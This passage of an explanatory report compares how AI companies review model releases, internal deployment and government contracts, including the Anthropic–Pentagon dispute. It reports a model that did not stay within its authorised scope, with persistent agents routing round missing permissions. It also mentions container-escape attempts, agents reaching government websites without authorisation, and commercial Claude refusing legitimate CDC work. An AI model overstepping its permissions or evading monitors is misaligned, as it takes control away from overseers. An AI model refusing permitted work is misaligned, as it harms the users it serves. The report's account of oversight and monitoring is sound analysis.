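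The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower launch. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk against the group's advice. He may also decide without the group's participation, because OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

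At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can make recommendations about a launch but cannot block it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. The committee, along with the full board, can also delay a launch, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

The framework does not say who writes the two reports. OpenAI's Preparedness team existed to do this kind of work, but the Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement to TNW, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams cover separate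 risks. Specialists who work alongside the engineers may get their warnings acted on sooner. But no single team has to present the whole case to the Safety Advisory Group, and some specialists may work in the teams whose product they assess.

For a major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. If the model is beyond High, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what California and EU law require and sets a much lower threshold for harm, close to the one in California's SB 53. It requires OpenAI to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and to name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who approves a deployment.

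### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others

Anthropic used to assign each model a required level of protection. Under the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. If Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until it could. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy and, with the chief executive, jointly made the final decision on a model.

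Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made two new kinds of document central. The company sets goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and assesses the dangers of its models and the protections against them in Risk Reports. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. It keeps both and has rules on publication, redaction and outside review.

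In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the company's management, new powers over this review. According to Anthropic, the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and the company has to brief it regularly. The trustees can use these powers to get a second opinion, but not to stop a release. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

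| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report if the model crosses a threshold | Risk Reports, alongside a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Who writes it | Framework names no author; risk specialists report to the head of safety | The company, with outside review of some reports |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Outside reviewers, whom the trust can request and approve |
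| Who decides | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) |
| Who can block or reverse | The board; the Safety Advisory Group cannot | The trust's review powers include no veto |
| What the company publishes | Tests, results, reasons and, beyond High, safeguards, with redactions | Risk Reports, with redactions |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, like OpenAI's framework, uses capability thresholds. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a threshold needs a safety case before external launch. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, and one of Google's internal governance bodies judges whether the argument holds. Meta's 2025 framework barred the company from releasing a model in its high-risk category until it had reduced the risk, and called for development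 to stop if the risk was critical. xAI's 2025 framework relied more on test scores, and called for a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that these policies tend to include conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, some internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates. But reviewers can have very different powers at different companies. At OpenAI, the panel that reviews the evidence gives advice that the chief executive may ignore. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, an internal body that reviews the evidence must be satisfied before the launch can go ahead.

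### More safeguards, staged access, delay and withdrawal

When a reviewer has doubts about a model, the company can usually add a safeguard and test again rather than simply approve or reject the model. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so most launches should need few new ones. This saves time, but it means that part of the Safety Advisory Group's job is to notice when an old safeguard no longer suits a new model.

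With staged access, a company controls who gets the model and can leave the model itself unchanged. Under OpenAI's framework, a company making a general release has to show that malicious users cannot get dangerous help, or that it would catch them in time. If it restricts access, it can instead argue that the people with access will not misuse the model. To support this argument, the framework suggests checking identities, limiting each customer's use and gradually extending access to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse at each stage.

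In April 2026, Anthropic used staged access for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Releasing it to everyone would have given attackers the tool on the same day as defenders, and withholding it entirely would have left the flaws for someone else to find. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models first to select partners.

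A restricted release is a limited test of how a later general release would go. Bank security engineers on a partner programme use a model to protect their own systems, so a month without abuse among them is weak evidence of what criminals would do with it. The company also has to decide when to widen access. OpenAI's framework recommends careful monitoring as access widens, but sets no minimum period and no number of incidents that would stop the next stage.

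Delaying a release keeps everyone outside the company from using the model while staff work on it. During the delay, the company can fix a fault in training without taking anything away from customers, and it can still decide not to release the model.

Written procedures for withdrawing a model after release are less detailed than those for releasing one. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working, it promises to check the information and review whether its safeguards suffice. In an emergency, it can ask the Safety Advisory Group for a fast-track review while the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leadership. For models covered by EU law, it must update its report if the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. But OpenAI sets no deadline for switching a model off and gives no one below the leadership an explicit right to do so.

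### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is OpenAI's clearest public example of a release stopped by review. On 28 September 2026, the company said it was holding the model back because its own researchers had security concerns. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, but that in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

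Jain said in a statement that the model was delayed because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The two are closely related because a persistent agent that meets an obstacle looks for another way round. This is useful when a program crashes, but dangerous when the obstacle is that the agent lacks permission.

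The finding fits the 2025 framework, even though it isn't about the model's knowledge of weapons or hacking. The framework separates harm by malicious users from harm by a misaligned model, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend. One possible argument that a model is safe in the second respect is that it reliably follows instructions. OpenAI lists attempts to escape a container, the restricted environment in which a model runs, among the evidence against that argument.

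It is unknown who made the decision. Under the framework, it belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Jain may have been that person, or she may only have explained Altman's decision. In her reported statement, she did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. She also did not give the number of tests, the failure rate or the level needed to meet the bar. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the model missed a standard OpenAI had set beforehand or whether executives judged the results too worrying once they saw them.

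A release in October would have been awkward even with better test results. That week, OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Altman was among those calling for the industry to slow down.

OpenAI dropped a planned release of a more capable model, citing the model's behaviour in tests. That is better evidence that review can change a decision than anything in a written framework. It doesn't show that the Safety Advisory Group could have blocked the release against Altman's wishes, because there is no sign that he wanted to release the model.

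### Companies set and revise their own thresholds

AI companies write the frameworks they must follow. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change to the rules and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same process as a launch. The chief executive or someone he designates can therefore decide both whether a model meets the rules and whether to change them. For the newer framework that covers legal duties, material changes go to the board's safety committee for oversight. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them, so a new rule can apply to a launch before the public has seen why the company adopted it.

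OpenAI says it revises the rules because knowledge about risks and safeguards keeps improving, and some revisions have made the tests better. It used to judge its safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but in 2025 it called this approach flawed and began to assess each safeguard separately. A model might fail a capability test because it refuses to answer, yet still help an attacker who knows how to get around the refusal.

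OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as strengthening the requirements for reducing severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported that one critic, though happy overall to see the update, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The revision also removed persuasion from the tracked risks. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often called for society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, thought OpenAI might now handle it through usage rules or leave it to regulation. OpenAI's legal compliance framework has since brought back part of this risk under "harmful manipulation", with election interference as an example. OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

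In 2025, OpenAI had no models at the Critical threshold and wrote that it expected to update its framework before it had one. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out that level in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the threshold. The old framework was still in force at that point.

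That framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted part of the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models bound for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Many other Astra workloads also stopped, but some that met new security requirements continued. OpenAI may regard those requirements as the Critical standard. If so, it wrote the standard and decided that its own work met it within days of finding that it might need one.

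The threshold still had an effect. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns for the first time, and that its framework had committed it to a pause at that threshold. A rule written in 2025 may have helped people inside the company argue for stopping in 2026, even though executives could have changed the rule.

### Allowances for competitors

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards in response to a rival. Suppose another company releases a model that helps novices make biological weapons and puts only weak filters on it. An attacker whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's model instead. OpenAI's filters then prevent less harm but still block as many students and vaccine researchers.

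The framework allows an adjustment in this situation only if OpenAI can rigorously confirm what the rival has done. OpenAI must also find that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition would work reasonably well between two companies with the same clause, since neither could go below the other. But one careless developer could still lead the rest to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

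Competitors can affect the decision in an ordinary review too. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not require public acknowledgement at this step, so readers of the published results may not learn how much a rival's release influenced the group's view of acceptable risk.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a separate section for Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

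Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This argument is serious when several companies have models of similar strength, because by pausing alone, Anthropic might lose its influence over the rest of the industry and delay dangerous capabilities by only a few months.

But the new condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is also when a company has most reason to cut corners. The company itself judges whether its lead is significant, knowing what it would lose by pausing. An employee who thought the safeguards inadequate could ask for a pause on that ground alone under the old pledge, but might now also have to show that the company is far enough ahead.

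GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adequate countermeasures. If Anthropic would not have paused under pressure, the old pledge falsely reassured outsiders. But now that the pledge is gone, critics can no longer hold the company to it.

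### Use inside the company before release

A review before public release comes too late for risks that arise while only the company's staff have the model. For weeks, only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. A model used internally can also reach systems that a customer's chatbot can't. OpenAI employees can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

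Companies have good reasons to start using a new model internally early. Their engineers are among the most expensive people in the industry, and a better model makes them faster. Stix and colleagues expect this to favour whichever company is already ahead, because its models help it to build the next ones. Internal use also produces evidence for the release review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, treats internal deployment as a stage at which the company closely monitors a model and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Some faults appear only when people give a model real work over several weeks, and employees can report these before the model is released.

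Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, when safeguards must be in place depends on the type of risk and the model's capability level. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI. A model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment, though security controls against theft apply earlier. Models that reach Critical need safeguards throughout development. The framework can also cover a powerful agent that OpenAI uses only internally, so a review can begin even if no product launch is planned.

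Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent across the industry. They recommended testing a system for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, before staff use it. They also proposed limiting who may use the system and creating a team to supervise internal deployment, with a board above that team. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework partly addressed this gap by extending its safety-case review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

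OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack. Its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. For models at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier model Sol, automated monitors must now watch all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and all evaluations that involve tools. The monitors alert the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

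This rule gives staff more power over a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a launch. Work should stop if the teams cannot agree about an alert, but the chief executive can release a model even if the Safety Advisory Group cannot agree about it. OpenAI has good reason to treat the two cases differently, since pausing a run for an afternoon costs much less than postponing a product. But a mistaken launch can also do more damage than a mistaken pause.

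OpenAI also wants to require written safety arguments earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for them. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, an outside organization where Stix and several of her co-authors work, will assess whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use.

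For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before "broader internal deployment". A model that fails it should not reach most of the company's staff. The word "broader" would still allow a smaller group to use the model before the evaluation is complete.

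## How a sensitive customer or use is reviewed

A model can pass its release review and still be a bad choice for a particular customer. Reviewing individual customers and uses is meant to catch this, but companies publish much less about it than about model review. Microsoft has a standing review process with written rules for what triggers it, and Anthropic lists its criteria for relaxing its rules for governments. OpenAI and Google disclose roughly which uses they prohibit, but little about who decides hard cases.

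### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* lists three triggers for a review. The first is a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides which patients get healthcare first. The second is significant physical or psychological injury, which covers systems such as factory safety alarms. The third is a threat to human rights, for example from cameras in public spaces that could restrict people's right to assemble. The triggers cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a customer's promise not to misuse a system doesn't exempt it from review.

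Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page, follows a police request for facial recognition through the review process. An employee submitted three proposed uses through a central intake tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who handles such questions for part of the business, then gathered the facts with the account team, the customers and the Office of Responsible AI. Champs also assess how a system would affect individuals and society, and look for guidance from similar past cases. If they find none, or the case needs more expertise, the case goes to a working group on sensitive uses. Microsoft may have changed this structure since, but the Office of Responsible AI still runs the programme.

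Relying on past cases saves time and makes decisions more consistent, but one lenient decision can lead to others. If reviewers once approved facial recognition for searching recorded footage, a later team may cite that approval to justify using it on live cameras, which affect far more people who are not suspected of anything.

Microsoft handled more than 450 of these cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week. That is nearly a quarter of all the cases since 2019. Almost 30% involved systems built for particular customers. Of these, about a fifth were in healthcare and life sciences and about a tenth in financial services. The breakdown doesn't give a share for defence or policing, and the number of reviews doesn't show how many proposals were narrowed or dropped.

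It is also unclear who can refuse a deal. Microsoft describes the office's job as oversight and guidance, which may or may not include the power to veto a sale that a division wants. A council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversees the programme, but it meets quarterly and, with nine cases arriving each week, can't look closely at more than a few. Some uses are subject to fixed rules instead. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft distinguishes sensitive uses from "restricted" ones, on which the Office of Responsible AI sets specific limits that it updates periodically.

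### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic has a usage policy for all customers and makes exceptions by contract. It announced the first exceptions, for selected US agencies, in *Expanding access to Claude for government* in 2024. The current *Usage Policy* allows the company to adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate.

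Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists five criteria for that judgment. Anthropic considers whether the model suits the proposed use, what the agency may legally do, whether the agency will keep talking to the company afterwards, what safeguards there are against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. Only the first is mainly about the model, so two intelligence services could request the same model for the same work and get different answers because one reports to a parliamentary committee and the other reports to nobody. Anthropic doesn't name the person or committee that makes the decision.

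The contracts can also be looser than the public page suggests. The page, dated 16 March 2026, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what Anthropic might allow and states that other bans remain, including those on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. But the policy that applied to Pentagon work in January already permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic may not regard a government's offensive operation as malicious, but someone who had read only the public page would have expected a stricter contract.

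OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its usage policies in January 2024. The October 2025 version bars national security and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them. So OpenAI requires a review for a contract like the one it signed with the Pentagon, but it doesn't explain in the policies who carries out the review or why it might refuse approval.

Google's AI Principles of 2018 listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025, and the principles now call for human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This makes it harder for a reviewer to turn down a weapons contract, because she can no longer point to the list and has to persuade colleagues who want the contract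 that its likely harms are too great.

### Four places to put a safeguard

Once reviewers have decided that a use is acceptable with limits, they have to decide where to put the limits.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | Who can remove it | On a classified network the company cannot see into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Nothing by itself; someone has to notice and report a breach | Both parties, by amending the contract | It still binds the customer, but the company may never hear of a breach |
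| Technical control | Requests that look harmful on their face | The company, by supplying a different model; for separate filters, also whoever runs the servers | Trained refusals keep working, but the company can't see or correct their errors |
| Company staff | Purposes and habits that a filter would miss | The customer, by withdrawing access or clearance | They may be the company's only view, and secrecy rules limit what they can report |
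| Monitoring | Patterns across many requests | Whoever controls the logs | The records stay with the customer |

These safeguards can be much weaker in a classified setting, as they are for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security customers. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs detectors that can sometimes intervene in real time, and holds users to its usage policy. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. In August, on evidence that the government did not dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made findings that contradict thezvi's claim in March that Claude Gov's filters could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely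 contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

Suppose an analyst on such a network asks the model to summarise one American's purchases, then another's travel, and repeats this for 400 people. No single request looks like mass surveillance, so the model will probably comply. The monitor might give the later prompts higher scores, but only the Pentagon can read the scores. A cleared engineer from the company might notice the pattern, if the Pentagon has let one into the room. Otherwise, the clause against mass surveillance works only if someone at the Pentagon decides to apply it.

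The clause can still be useful because it may allow the other safeguards to exist. If a contract permits every lawful use, a supplier could breach it by building a filter that refuses some lawful requests. According to thezvi, both Anthropic and the Pentagon cared so much about the wording because they believed this, though he adds that they may have been wrong. An explicit ban gives engineers a legal basis for the filter.

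Technical controls have a drawback too, because they block some legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers still cited the refusals repeatedly in 2026 as a reason to distrust the company.

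Giving an AI company's staff the power to decide how a customer uses its model can cause conflict. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, said that on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic could see the proposal as flexible, since it would have allowed uses that the contract otherwise banned. But an officer in the middle of an operation can't reasonably wait for a company to answer the phone. A military customer would be much more likely to accept engineers whose role is to explain where the model tends to fail.

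### "All lawful purposes"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Under such a term, the supplier's own list of banned uses no longer applies, and the law is the only limit on what the customer can do. The customer's lawyers decide, at least at first, what the law allows. The supplier could in theory dispute their interpretation, but it won't know about it when the use is on a classified network.

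A lot can depend on that reading. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, showed how a determined government lawyer might get around even OpenAI's added limits on surveillance. US surveillance law defines "surveillance" as intercepting communications, so it would not cover an analyst who searches purchased location records for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight. Carson didn't predict that the department would argue this, and he thought the added language was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith.

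The clause's limits also change whenever the law does. If Congress stopped agencies from buying location data, the contract would tighten without any negotiation. If Congress or the president permitted a kind of monitoring that is illegal today, the supplier would already have agreed to it. A ban written into the contract would stay the same in both cases. Anthropic worried that the law was out of date, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

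A small qualifier can matter as much as the main clause. During the talks, Michael wanted a term under which the department would ensure human oversight and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words gave the department a way out of the commitment. The department could have had an honest reason to use it, since an enemy might find the off switch, as thezvi points out, but the department alone would have decided whether it needed an off switch.

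There is a strong democratic case for the clause, because voters can remove a president who misuses military power but not the board of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, took this position in court, arguing that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the people. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* explains this position and adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. There is also a practical argument that if a dozen suppliers each had their own list, an officer would have to remember which model she may use for which task.

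This argument is strongest against a supplier that wants a say in particular operations, which Amodei had disclaimed on 26 February when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It is weaker against a supplier that declines in advance to sell its product for a certain use, since the government can then buy from someone else. Elections also do little to settle whether a model is reliable enough to choose a target, and the company that trained and tested the model often knows more about that than the minister does.

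### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both had been in its terms for Pentagon work from the start, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

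Amodei defended the two lines on somewhat different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake would be, an objection that a better model could one day remove. He also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended if it were used for surveillance, but his main objection there was to gaps in the law, which a better model would not close.

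He and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the two sides had settled most of the language by late February. Anthropic had offered to allow some work under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, and the Pentagon was ready to give up most uses of "as appropriate". The Pentagon still insisted on analysing large amounts of public and third-party data about Americans. If this account is right, the sides disagreed about a specific use and not just about who was in charge.

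Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not give way, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or to obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The first threat would treat Anthropic as too dangerous to buy from, although the second implied that the department could not do without it. Amodei refused two days later, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it requested. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

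Amodei handled the correspondence himself, and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, joined him at the meeting. It is less clear who else at the company had to agree before he refused. Because he made the refusal public after nearly three months of talks, it is one of the better documented cases of a company turning down a use, but his emails are not a record of how Anthropic reviewed that use.

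### The Pentagon's reasons and the two courts

Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Michael gave the written justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's terms of service, its supposed demand for an approval role and its increasingly hostile statements to the press, and wrote that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation.

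Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who blocked the measures provisionally in March and ruled against them in August, found little evidence for the technical claims. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has supplied it. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the cloud provider and the department test before use. The complaint about the operation was based solely on a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object. On 4 March, two days after his memo, Michael emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here." Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic posed an unacceptable threat to national security. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and had denied it a fair chance to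 respond beforehand, but she stressed that the department is free to choose its own suppliers.

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. When it refused to suspend the other designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the company could lose billions in revenue.

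In its September judgment, the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that satisfied it. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would breach its terms. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the statute doesn't require malice, unlike the one in the California case. The dissenting judge thought the statute did require malice.

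This ruling matters to anyone who reviews a government contract because it treats ordinary safeguards as evidence against the supplier. The two incidents were a model declining a request and a company pointing to its contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm would also be a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees to a war zone without protection. The majority might answer that a truck company can't train its trucks to refuse orders. But every supplier of a trained model influences what the model will refuse, so this reasoning could apply to all of Anthropic's rivals.

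On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, both judgments stand. Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the department can use the other to keep Anthropic out of its contracts. The department had set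 itself a deadline of 30 September to end all work with the company.

### How other suppliers decided on classified work

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that "have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. He was bargaining at the time, so this is weak evidence of what those companies discussed internally. Under his January order, a company that wanted a new contract had to accept "any lawful use" or negotiate further limits, as OpenAI did on surveillance.

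xAI, like OpenAI, signed for classified work before its models were ready for those networks, according to thezvi. The Pentagon's list of eight suppliers in May doesn't show who at each company reviewed the terms or whether anyone objected. Any such work at Google now falls under its revised principles, without the old list of refusals.

Companies also have to decide without knowing what their rivals were offered. OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from discussing terms with Anthropic, so it could not ask which clauses Anthropic's lawyers had found weak. Each company's reviewers may therefore have to find the same loophole separately, while the Pentagon takes part in every negotiation and can learn from all of them.

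### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A company can also review a use after deployment. In May 2025, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then brought in an outside law firm for a second review. In September, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel.

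Microsoft already had a rule against supplying technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, but its own checks missed the problem, which journalists found. Smith said the company relied on business records for its review, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and did not look at the customer's data. These records were enough to act on because the data sat on Microsoft's own servers, where the company could see how much the customer used and switch off a service. Anthropic can do neither on the Pentagon's networks.

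The case supports keeping the right to suspend a service even when the company cannot see what the customer does with it. It also shows the risk of relying on review after launch, because the people whose calls were recorded had already lost their privacy by the time Microsoft acted.

### Whether safety frameworks cover contracts

None of the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appears to require separate approval of a contract. They set conditions based on what a model can do, so a company can supply an approved model to a new ministry without consulting the people who reviewed its release. Microsoft comes closest to combining the review of models with the review of contracts. Its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for all its AI products, includes the requirements of its frontier framework for powerful models. High-impact uses, including custom systems, also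 go through a Sensitive Uses review.

Anthropic allows exceptions for governments only on models at ASL-2, the level of protection below ASL-3. No agency, however good its oversight, should therefore get looser terms for a model dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards. It is unclear how Anthropic applies this rule to its newest models. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, which is far more capable than the models for which Anthropic designed ASL-2. The agency may be using it only for defensive work that the ordinary policy already allows.

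## Cases in which internal review was skipped or gave the wrong answer

Former OpenAI staff have testified that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft skipped, or nearly skipped, their joint review of new models in 2022 and 2023. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta carried out reviews but still approved things that they withdrew after outsiders noticed them. More time would not have helped much in most of these cases.

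### The test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review new models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. A joint committee made sense because Microsoft could release OpenAI's models in its own products without OpenAI launching anything.

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the joint board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified about the test in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

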